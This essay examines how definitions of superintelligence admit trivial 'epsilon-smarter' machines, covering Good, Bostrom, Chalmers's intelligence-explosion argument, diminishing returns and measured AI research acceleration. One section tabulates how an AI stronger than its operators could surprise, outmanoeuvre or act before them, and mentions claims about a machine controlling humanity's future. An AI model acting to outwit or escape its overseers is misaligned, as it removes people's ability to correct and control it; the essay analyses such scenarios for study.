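# The "epsilon-smarter" problem: why defining superintelligence as "smarter than humans" admits trivial cases

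## How superintelligence is defined and why a tiny lead satisfies the definition

Superintelligence is intelligence above the human level, and the word nearly always refers to machines. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that performs above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks, by a margin that depends on the definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Writers differ on which human sets the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the median person.

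Defining superintelligence as "more intelligent than any human" sets no minimum lead. Suppose a laboratory gives a machine every cognitive test that people take, and the machine beats the best human score on each one by a single point. The machine is superintelligent under this definition, and so is one that leads by a hundredth of a point. Mathematicians write epsilon for an arbitrarily small positive quantity, so such a machine can be called "epsilon-smarter" than humans. It is a trivial case, meaning that it satisfies the wording of the definition but is not what almost anyone who talks about superintelligence has in mind.

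A machine that is one point ahead of humans on every test is an idealisation. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and to make surprising errors even where it is otherwise strong. But if a definition requires a lead on every task, an uneven machine qualifies once its weakest ability passes that of the best human, and its lead on that task may be tiny. By then it may be far ahead on other tasks, which would make the case much less trivial, but the definition doesn't require this.

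### The definitions in date order

The older definitions exclude a machine that is only one point smarter than humans, because they include the words "far" or "much". The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, required that an "ultraintelligent" machine "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, and he counted wisdom, social ability and creativity in science among them.

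In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote of a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest. This wording drops the word "best" from his earlier definition, so it is less clear which humans he meant. Another passage in the book, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, requires the machine to greatly outperform "the best current human minds", but only across many very general domains. Yudkowsky's term "strongly superhuman", from his entry *Superintelligent*, also includes a significant margin.

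The words "far", "much" and "greatly" all exclude a machine that is one point ahead, but they don't specify whether a machine ten points ahead qualifies. Wilks notes that Bostrom concedes his definition is vague.

Requiring a large lead can also fail if the lead is measured in the wrong quantity. Wilks describes a passage in which Bostrom imagines Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, extended to hold something like the Library of Congress. Bostrom concludes that this system would know much more than any human, think vastly faster and be at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks disagrees, arguing that Watson did not understand the texts it searched and won largely because it could press the button sooner than a human hand can. If he is right, an enormous lead in stored text and speed is no better evidence of superintelligence than a tiny lead in something that matters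 to intelligence.

Authors tend to drop the qualifier when they want something they can measure or prove theorems about. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) formally defines a "superhuman AGI" in terms of games. The AGI must outperform the human player in at least one game, and the human must not outperform it in any. Expert judges must also find its play no worse than average. The definition does not specify how large the AGI's lead must be.

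The best-known definition of this kind comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by performance and generality. The lowest performance level, "Emerging", is about equal to an unskilled human. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. At the top level, a "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans", and a general system that does this is an ASI. A system can reach the top level without any of the abilities the researchers say an ASI might have, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. These examples clearly show that they expected more than a narrow win, but the definition doesn't require it.

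Other writers have repeated the short definition. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes superintelligence as more capable of intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans. *Superintelligence*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, opens with "a being with superhuman intelligence" and then quotes Bostrom's "much smarter" definition as a more specific statement of the same idea, although the two definitions are not equivalent.

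The definition may be loose partly because of an expectation about timing. Bostrom thinks superhuman intelligence is only a short distance beyond human level, and that AI may well pass human level without slowing down. Someone who expects this has little reason to care how to classify a machine only slightly smarter than the best human.

Under the bare comparison, a system S is superintelligent if its performance exceeds the human standard, H. A system that scores H + ε therefore qualifies for every ε greater than zero. There is no smallest qualifying lead, because half of any qualifying lead also qualifies. A definition with a margin instead requires performance of at least H + m, where m is the minimum lead. Good and Bostrom wanted m to be well above zero but never gave it a value. Morris and colleagues draw a definite line but require no margin above H.

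Another option is to raise H. Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. A machine that beat such a collective by one point would meet that part of their definition, but few people would call the machine trivial.

### The six parts of a definition

Every definition of this type has six parts, even if its author didn't consider all of them. The table lists them with the choices Morris and colleagues made for ASI.

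| Part | What it settles | Choice in Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision or argument that the definition serves | Comparing models, assessing risk, tracking progress |
| Comparison class | The humans to beat: the median person, the best individual, a team or a large organisation | Every individual human |
| Problem class | The tasks on which the comparison takes place | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills; no fixed list |
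| Scale | How performance becomes a number or a rank | Percentiles among adults who have the skill |
| Margin | The minimum lead over the human standard | None |
| Test conditions | The time, tools, attempts and money that each side may use | Mostly open; whether humans may use tools could depend on the task |

A definition's purpose comes first because it constrains the other choices. Good wanted a premise for an argument. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Morris and colleagues wanted a scale for ranking systems of very different strength. A definition in a bill or a forecasting question has to let someone answer yes or no.

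A careless choice in any other part of the definition can admit absurd cases, even when the required margin is large. The notes of the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through Bostrom's book, give an example about human-level AI. If the measure is the share of human jobs that machines have taken over, then machines reached human level long ago, because almost everyone used to work in farming. By that measure, farm machinery might count as human-level AI. A larger margin would not exclude it, since tractors far outperform people with hand tools.

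Adding a margin to the definition from Morris and colleagues would also require changing its scale, because percentiles don't measure how far a system is ahead of the best human. If one million adults have a skill, a system at the 99th percentile may still have 10,000 people above it. A system that beats all but one of the million is still "Exceptional", and it becomes "Superhuman" at that skill by beating one more person. Above that point, a machine slightly better than the best human has the same rank as one immeasurably better.

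### Trivial cases at the DeepMind top level

The one-point machine meets the definition at the top level because the definition requires no minimum margin. Five other candidates help show what the remaining parts of the definition do. All five fail as they stand, but three would pass with small changes.

Start with a new smartest human, someone who edges past everybody alive. She is not AI, so she falls outside the scheme. She would probably fail on performance too, because Morris and colleagues apply their levels task by task and ask for the given performance on most tasks. Three invented people on three tests show the difference this makes:

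| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| Ben | 50 | 96 | 58 | 68 |
| Chen | 62 | 57 | 94 | 71 |
| Newcomer | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| One-point machine | 96 | 97 | 95 | 96 |

The newcomer has the best average of any human but loses every test to somebody. On a scale with a single overall score, she counts as smarter than everyone else, and an AI with her results would be superintelligent under a bare comparison. It would not come close under the task-by-task version. In the opening example, scoring one point better on every test is a tiny lead over the record holders, but the last row shows that it is an average lead of 24 points over the best individual. How trivial the case looks depends on whether H is the record holders or the best individual.

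The definition sets no date for the comparison with humans. A machine slightly smarter than the smartest person could therefore be an ASI this year and stop being one when a more gifted person grows up, even if the machine hasn't changed.

Another case is a software copy of the best human that runs 1% faster, finishing an hour's work in 59 minutes and 24 seconds. One copy fails for the same reason as the newcomer, since its original is not the best at most things. A system that holds copies of all the record holders, and gives each task to the right copy, passes wherever speed affects the score. Copying doesn't disqualify it, because Morris and colleagues judge systems by their capabilities and disregard the processes behind them. If there is no time limit and no credit for speed, the copies tie with their originals and the system fails. Whether the 1% counts therefore depends on the test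 conditions and the scale, but where it does count, it is enough, because the definition sets no minimum margin. Bostrom does recognise superintelligence through speed, but he means a much larger speedup. According to the summary of his chapter in *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind.

Companies are an older problem for definitions of superintelligence, because a large firm can do things no individual can, such as design an airliner. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his 1997 definition because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. His example is that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Morris and colleagues exclude companies by putting computing with humans in the loop at Level 0, "No AI". This level includes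 Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay.

That exclusion depends on who does the work. If a thousand copies of an AI that equals but does not surpass the best human specialists replaced the staff, Level 0 would no longer apply. The all-machine firm would outperform every individual human on any task that workers can divide among themselves, simply because it has more workers. If such tasks make up most of the problem class, the firm is an ASI, even though none of its members is smarter than a human expert. It qualifies because the definition compares it with individual humans, not groups. It is debatable whether this case is trivial. Genewein and colleagues set their bar at expert collectives partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives.

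A calculator beats all humans at arithmetic, but, as Wilks observes, no one considers fast calculators intelligent. Morris and colleagues likewise put calculator software at Level 0. Even without that level, it would stay out of the ASI cell because it does only one thing, just as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, appears in their table as superhuman but narrow. The problem class therefore excludes narrow systems here. It excludes less in the 2022 game definition, which requires a win in only one game. If a machine that ties with humans at everything is given a calculator, it wins at arithmetic and loses at nothing, so it is a superhuman AGI under that definition as long as the judges find its play no worse than average.

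The last candidate is a human with a better tool. Someone with a chess program on a phone can beat every unaided player in the world. Morris and colleagues would presumably treat this pair, too, as humans in the loop. The case is harder when the AI system has the tools. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit an awkward consequence, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If humans must work without tools, a system of ordinary ability with good software attached may outperform 100% of them on many tasks because of the test conditions.

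Burnell and colleagues want humans and AI to have the same access to external tools. That is fairer, but H still changes because human tools keep improving. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people with unrestricted tools could always reach ASI level on a task by building an ASI and then asking it for the answer.

### Three complaints that sound alike

People may object to the epsilon-smarter case on the grounds that a tiny lead can't be distinguished from noise, that any threshold is arbitrary, or that this threshold is too low. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other two.

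Noise makes it harder to tell whether an AI system meets the definition. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task. A bare comparison also uses the best human result as its standard, and they point out that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is difficult to quantify. The best person in a sample may also be well below the best person in the world.

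Better statistics can deal with much of this. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines a superintelligence level at which the system must beat expert ensembles by a statistically significant margin and meet other requirements, such as sustained self-improvement. The test for each family of tasks is the average lead divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The suggested threshold is 2, roughly the usual 95% criterion.

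Suppose the score differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 point, and the machine needs an average lead of 2 points. With 10,000 tasks it needs 0.2 points, and with a million it needs 0.02, so the required lead shrinks towards zero as the test grows. The criterion is useful for establishing that a lead exists, but an epsilon-smarter system will qualify as superintelligent under it if the test is long enough. Choosing the scale and the test conditions, including the number of tasks and repeats, answers the objection about noise.

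The arbitrariness of a threshold is a logical problem, so neither more testing nor a higher threshold will fix it. If the required margin is 20 points, a machine 20.1 points ahead is superintelligent and a machine 19.9 points ahead is not, though the two differ by only 0.2 points, less than the one point that separated the original machine from the best human. This problem is related to the sorites argument, the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. It can be answered with a policy for cases just below the threshold, or with a definition that has no threshold. Genewein and colleagues take the second approach. They treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need for a precise threshold, provided that a significant difference separates AGI from ASI. That suits a report on possible routes from AGI to ASI, but it would not suit someone settling a bet, who needs a definite answer about whether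 a given machine qualifies.

The remaining complaint is that the line is too low, which is what most people have in mind when they first encounter the one-point machine. They accept that the lead is real and that a line must go somewhere, but they want it higher. Requiring a margin would raise it, and a stronger comparison class can partly do the same. But Genewein and colleagues, whose own bar is very high, allow that a system with only human-expert ability across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. No person has ever been expert at so many tasks. Whether the definition should include such a machine depends on what the definition is for.

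## Deciding what the definition is for, and whether a tiny lead matters

Whether the one-point machine is a trivial case depends on what the definition of "superintelligence" is for. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion seems to work even if the first machine is only slightly better than its designers at designing machines, so a tiny lead could have enormous consequences. The claim that nobody could outwit a superintelligence requires a much larger lead, so a definition that suits Good's argument may not suit this claim.

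### The intelligence-explosion argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's few sentences into a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one far above that. AI+ is a bare comparison, so an epsilon-smarter machine is an AI+ but not an AI++. The argument then runs:

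1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

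For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The second premise depends on people building AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction isn't extendible, and neither is brain emulation alone, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy smarter. He thinks machine learning probably is extendible.

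The third premise makes a tiny lead matter. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ builds a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, that system does the same, and after enough rounds the result is AI++. This step assumes Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

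The argument sets no minimum for δ, but a smaller δ means more generations are needed to reach superintelligence. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, this takes 49 generations. At 1% it takes 463, and at 0.01% about 46,000. He also allows that the proportionality thesis may hold only for a limited number of generations, perhaps 100. Over 100 generations, 1% steps multiply intelligence by only 2.7, and reaching 100 times the human level requires steps of at least 4.7%. A very small lead is therefore enough only if the thesis holds for many more generations.

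δ is the machine's lead over its creator, which may be a whole laboratory. A machine one point ahead of each researcher there could still be worse at designing AI than all of them working together. Its existence would then be no reason to expect it to build a better successor unaided.

### The argument without a measure of intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, or that anyone can compare it between humans and machines. Chalmers restates the argument for them using two capacities, a self-amplifying one called G and whichever one people care about, such as the ability to do science.

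He writes G′(x) for the highest level of G that system x can give to a system it creates. G is "self-amplifying" for people if they can create a system with more G than they have, and if each proportional increase in G among that system's descendants brings at least as large a proportional increase in G′. If G is self-amplifying and people can build a system with 1.01 times their own G, that system can build one with at least 1.01 times its own G, and so on. His other assumption is that a high enough level of G always brings any given level of the capacity that people care about. If both assumptions hold and nothing interferes, both capacities explode.

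Programming ability is one of his candidates for G, with some specific reasoning ability as the other capacity. The link between the two can be indirect. For example, better programmers may be better at creating happy systems even if they are no happier themselves.

In this version, a one-point lead on tests of law, medicine and history would contribute nothing unless those abilities helped the machine design AI. A machine well behind humans in all three could start the process if it were good enough at AI research. Chalmers points out that the process need not start at human level, because a much less intelligent system could in principle improve itself step by step. The human standard therefore serves only as the clearest example of a level from which designers might build something better than themselves.

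### What happens to a 1% gain

Chalmers recognises that the proportionality thesis could fail through diminishing returns. In his example, a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Let ε be the first gain, as a share of human level, and let r be the size of each gain divided by the one before. The total is

ε + εr + εr² + … = ε/(1 − r)

if r is less than 1. In Chalmers's example r is 0.5, so the gains add up to 20% and no more. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The table compares a first gain of 1% with one a hundred times smaller.

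| r | First gain of 1% | First gain of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Total of 2% | Total of 0.02% |
| 0.9 | Total of 10% | Total of 0.1% |
| 0.99 | Total of 100% | Total of 1% |
| 1 | No limit; passes human level by 100% after 100 generations | No limit; takes 10,000 generations |
| 1.1 | No limit; takes 26 generations | No limit; takes 73 generations |

In these sums, each gain is a percentage of the original human level. If each gain is instead a percentage of the level reached so far, the 2% total hardly changes, but the total for r = 0.99 rises from 100% to about 171%.

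If r is well below 1, an epsilon-smarter machine is about as trivial as it looks, since all its descendants together add only a few times its own small lead. If r is above 1, the size of the first lead hardly matters, because making it a hundred times smaller adds only 47 generations. Someone who includes the one-point machine in a definition because it could start an intelligence explosion is therefore betting that r is above 1.

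The value of r doesn't determine how long each generation takes. Suppose the first takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations would fit into two years, but with r = 0.5 they would add only 2% in total. Now suppose r is 1, so the gains never shrink, and the first generation again takes a year, but each one after it takes 20% longer than the last. Reaching double the human level would take a hundred generations, or about 414 million years.

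Chalmers similarly distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers design still faster ones, and he doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. But he adds that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of an explosion's effects. A machine stuck at 2% above human level might therefore matter a great deal if it ran a thousand times faster.

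### Do the gains shrink?

The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the gains probably do shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He argues that being smarter doesn't prevent this decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem. Even a slow decline adds up over many cycles of self-improvement. In the table, a first gain of 1%, with each later gain only 1% smaller than the one before, never leads to more than double human level.

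Chalmers suggested that a small difference in design capacity can have large effects. He wrote that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. That objection also applies to the one-point machine, which may score higher than humans on intelligence tests without being better at design.

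Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against growth over many orders of magnitude. So his argument is compatible with an epsilon-smarter machine building a somewhat better one, and with several more rounds after that.

His example of computer chips can also support the other side. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, but chips kept improving at the same rate because companies put far more people and money into the work. Falling productivity stops growth only if research effort doesn't rise fast enough to make up for it. Thorstad considers the growth in chip spending unsustainable. In AI research, however, each improvement to the AI may add research effort, so the outcome depends on whether effort rises faster than productivity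 falls.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, simulates this contest. It starts from the point at which AI does all AI research and estimates how long each further doubling of AI's speed-up of that research would take. One version holds computing power and coding ability fixed, so only "research taste" improves, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and interpreting results. In the median case, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the group's earlier model for its *AI 2027* scenario.

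These ratios compare how long successive doublings take, so they are not values of r. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 13 years when each takes 20% longer than the last, five years when all take equally long, and about 1.6 years when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case, growth therefore slows but does not stop. The calculation leaves out increases in computing power and improvements in coding, which would speed growth up, as well as any upper limit on intelligence. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the inputs are intuitive guesses.

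The group has since changed the model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added the time developers need to retrain a system before they can use a new algorithm, which makes very fast growth less likely. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by that date below 4%, so they moved their forecasts earlier. The 20% and 38% figures thus come from a model that has since underestimated how much AI speeds up AI research.

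The estimate of 1.7 is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

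*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That weakens any claim that returns have already fallen sharply. But Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example also applies, because a year of fast progress is still a small part of the curve.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third a bit stronger. His view of the second has changed only slightly, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He concludes that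 it "could still go either way", which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more sceptical. He thinks extra compute for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration, since METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute. He also argues that faster AI research is no evidence that AI will surpass experts in other fields, where a lack of data may hold it back. In Chalmers's terms, G may explode while the capacities people care about do not. A machine's lead over humans in AI research could then grow without limit without making it superintelligent under a broad definition.

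### Many copies of a slightly better worker

A machine with a tiny lead can also matter without building a better successor, because companies can copy software and run it fast. Suppose a system is 1% more productive than the best human researcher, and a company runs 1,000 copies at ten times human speed. If the work divides cleanly, the copies do as much work as 10,100 such researchers. With no lead they would do the work of 10,000, and with a 1% deficit 9,900, so nearly all of the gain comes from the number of copies and their speed.

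The AI Futures Project's earlier milestone for a "superhuman coder" can be met through speed and numbers, with no more skill than the best human coder has. The AI has to be as productive as a company would be with 30 copies of each of its coders, all as skilled as its best one and working 30 times faster. That amounts to 900 times as many hours of work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes simulations in which research output mostly rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. It concludes that current trends would probably lead to extremely powerful AI even without superhuman research taste.

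However, work rarely divides cleanly. A rough check of the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the benefit of extra coders grows with about the square root of their number, so 100 times as many coders would get about as much done as the original coders working 10 times faster. Some steps may also be impossible to speed up. Thorstad points out that if one-tenth of a process keeps its old pace, the whole process can run at most ten times faster, however many copies work on the rest.

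A small lead may still affect a company's decisions. The company has a reason to keep human researchers while they are better at some part of the job, and loses that reason once the machine leads on every part. But if the machine is much cheaper, the company may replace them while the machine is still slightly worse. The machine's cost, speed and number of copies would predict these decisions better than its lead does.

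A safety policy can set a threshold without comparing AI to humans. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's policy. The company crosses it when AI capabilities advance, or seem set to advance, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI doing that research. AI could meet this threshold even if it were worse than the best researchers. In the simulations that Lifland and colleagues matched to the recent acceleration, the median AI had only the research taste of a median researcher.

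### Claims that need a large lead

People often say that nobody could foresee a superintelligence's plans, check its work or resist it. Each of these claims becomes true at a different level of ability relative to the people dealing with the system. Alignment researchers study how to make AI do what people intend, and the table follows a scale they use for ability within a single domain.

| The AI compared with its operators | What they need to worry about |
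|---|---|
| Can do nothing that they can't | No tactic should surprise them |
| Weaker overall, but finds some unexpected moves | A tactic may surprise them, but the overall result should not |
| Wins some contests and loses others | They may lose, and a barrier that only human-level ability can break may fail |
| Equals exceptionally able people | It will probably notice any strategy that they notice |
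| Always wins | Its plans may be beyond their ability to predict, and it may do things they thought too difficult |
| Gains nothing from their advice | It will see every opportunity that they see |
| Far stronger | It may win from a much worse position, or act before they can react |

Machines don't always reach the levels in this order. A machine can be far stronger than people in a complicated domain and still make odd mistakes that an expert would catch. People can already play very simple games such as noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be far stronger at them.

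In a contest, the one-point machine would probably belong two rows above "always wins", even though it beats the best human score on every test. Under the usual Elo formula for chess ratings, a machine rated one point above the best human would take 50.1% of the available points on average, leaving the human 49.9%. To expect 99%, it would need a lead of about 800 rating points.

A small lead can matter more when a contest is repeated. A machine with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent bets of equal size has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. A small lead could therefore be very valuable in financial trading, which offers many chances to use it, but much less so in a one-time conflict.

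A similar distinction applies to predicting a machine's plans. Anyone who could predict every move of a slightly stronger chess player could play just as well, so even a tiny lead rules out perfect prediction. But people can defend themselves without perfect prediction, and they regularly prepare for slightly better opponents. The claim that no preparation would help holds only if the machine's lead is much larger.

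Whether people can check the machine's work depends on the task as well as the size of its lead. People can easily check a finished sudoku even if nobody could have solved it as quickly. Even an ordinary consultant's advice about a company's strategy for the next decade is hard to check. A large lead makes checking harder mainly when people have to follow the reasoning to judge the answer.

The largest claims are about control over humanity's future. Thorstad notes that most advocates of the singularity hypothesis have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. They suggest that such a machine might upload every living person as a digital simulation or make humanity extinct at will. He argues that advocates still have to explain why even a lead that large would bring such powers.

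An argument can go wrong by using "superintelligence" for both ends of this range. Someone might argue that superintelligence is close because AI will soon pass the best human at everything, then conclude that people must prepare for something they can't resist. The first claim concerns AI+ and the second AI++. Chalmers's third premise would connect them, but it depends on the proportionality thesis or something like it. Anyone who leaves that premise out has shown only that an epsilon-smarter machine is close.

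A writer who needs both ideas should therefore use two terms, as Chalmers does. The table gives the lead that each common purpose requires.

| Purpose of the definition | Lead over humans it needs |
|---|---|
| Arguing that AI will keep improving itself | No fixed lead; AI must be good enough at AI research, and its gains must not shrink too fast |
| Triggering a policy on AI-driven research | None; the policy can measure the pace of progress |
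| Estimating the effects of cheap machine labour | None; cost, speed and number of copies matter more |
| Recording that AI has passed the best human | Any lead that a test can detect |
| Claiming that people would lose a single contest | Enough to win nearly every time |
| Claiming that nobody could resist it | Very large, and over organised groups as well as individuals |

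## Choosing which humans the machine must beat

Whether a tiny lead is trivial depends heavily on which humans the machine is compared with. A machine one point ahead of the median adult is still behind almost half of all adults, but one that was a point ahead of the entire field of cancer research would be unlike anything that exists today.

The phrase "human level" doesn't specify which humans the machine must beat. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks "which humans, and at which capabilities", objecting that people differ so much in any kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level.

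### The median person

Half of humanity is smarter than the median human on a single overall scale, so beating the median is useless as a definition of superintelligence. The standard is much stricter if it applies to each task separately. If abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten tests in a set of ten, and we would expect fewer than one among eight billion people to do so on 33 tests. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so more people would pass. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard for AGI, but they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks because current models already are.

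AI has passed a median-human standard on at least one demanding test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation treats this as surpassing human parity in efficiency but doesn't claim the model is an AGI.

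The median in this comparison covers only the players who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game that twelve people tried and only two finished, so the human standard for its last level comes from those two players. Even a definition based on "the median person" has to specify which people are included.

### The best human

The standard for ARC-AGI-3 was originally the second-best human player, but ARC Prize dropped it because luck had too much influence. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know the best route, and a wrong guess made the lowest action count impossible to achieve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the benchmark, defends a standard near the middle of human performance as more resistant to outliers.

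Small groups make this problem worse. Suppose an ability follows a normal distribution and researchers test many separate groups of ten people. The best score varies from group to group with a standard deviation 0.59 times that of the ability itself. The ratio is 0.46 for the second-best score and 0.37 for the median.

The best score also rises with the number of people in the sample. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected best of n people, in standard deviations above the mean:

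(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The table applies it to samples of different sizes. The third column gives the result on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as in IQ tests. The last column shows how many of the eight billion people alive would still beat a machine that had just passed the best person in the sample.

| People in the sample | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | On an IQ-type scale | People who would still beat the machine |
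|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 | About 490 million |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 | About 4.8 million |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 173 | About 4,500 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 196 | Fewer than one, on average |

The formula is meant for samples of up to 100 million, so the last row is an extrapolation, but the standard theory for very large samples gives nearly the same value. Only the sample size changes between rows; people's abilities stay the same. If a laboratory tests 1,000 people and announces that its machine has beaten "the best human", millions of other people might still be able to beat it.

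The best human at a skill also tends to be better when more people take it up. *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* recounts an argument that Charness and Gerchak made about chess, where far more men than women compete. Even if both groups have the same distribution of ability, the top ten of 100 million men will be much better on average than the top ten of 50,000 women. By the formula, the best man should be about 1.5 standard deviations ahead of the best woman. It is therefore easier for a machine to beat the best human at a rare skill than at a popular one, even if the two skills are equally hard.

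Human records also rise over time. *Records in a changing world* describes a model by Yang in which ability stays constant while the population grows. In this model, the chance that a new generation produces a record equals its share of everyone who has competed so far. Yang estimated that the population grew by 8% between Olympic Games, which implies a record in about 7% of Games, or one every 54 years for each event. Actual records came too often for population growth alone to explain. But *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) reports an analysis by Gembris and colleagues in which records in only some athletic events improved faster than constant ability would predict.

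Once the sample is all of humanity, the standard is fairly stable. Doubling the population to 16 billion would raise the expected best score by only about 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on the IQ-type scale. Chance has a slightly larger effect, since another eight billion people with the same distribution of ability could easily have a best member three points higher or lower. Either effect could reverse a one-point lead by a machine, but not a 50-point lead. These figures assume that ability follows a bell curve even at the extreme, which nobody can check for the best person in eight billion.

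A definition that uses the best human can avoid some of this by specifying a date and a record, such as the highest score in a named competition by the end of 2026. This would make clear what the machine has to beat, though a tiny lead would still be enough.

### Teams of people

On tasks where teamwork helps, requiring the machine to beat a human team rules out a system that scores one point above the best individual. It still admits a system that is only slightly better than the team, such as six copies of a good AI specialist that get more done than five human specialists.

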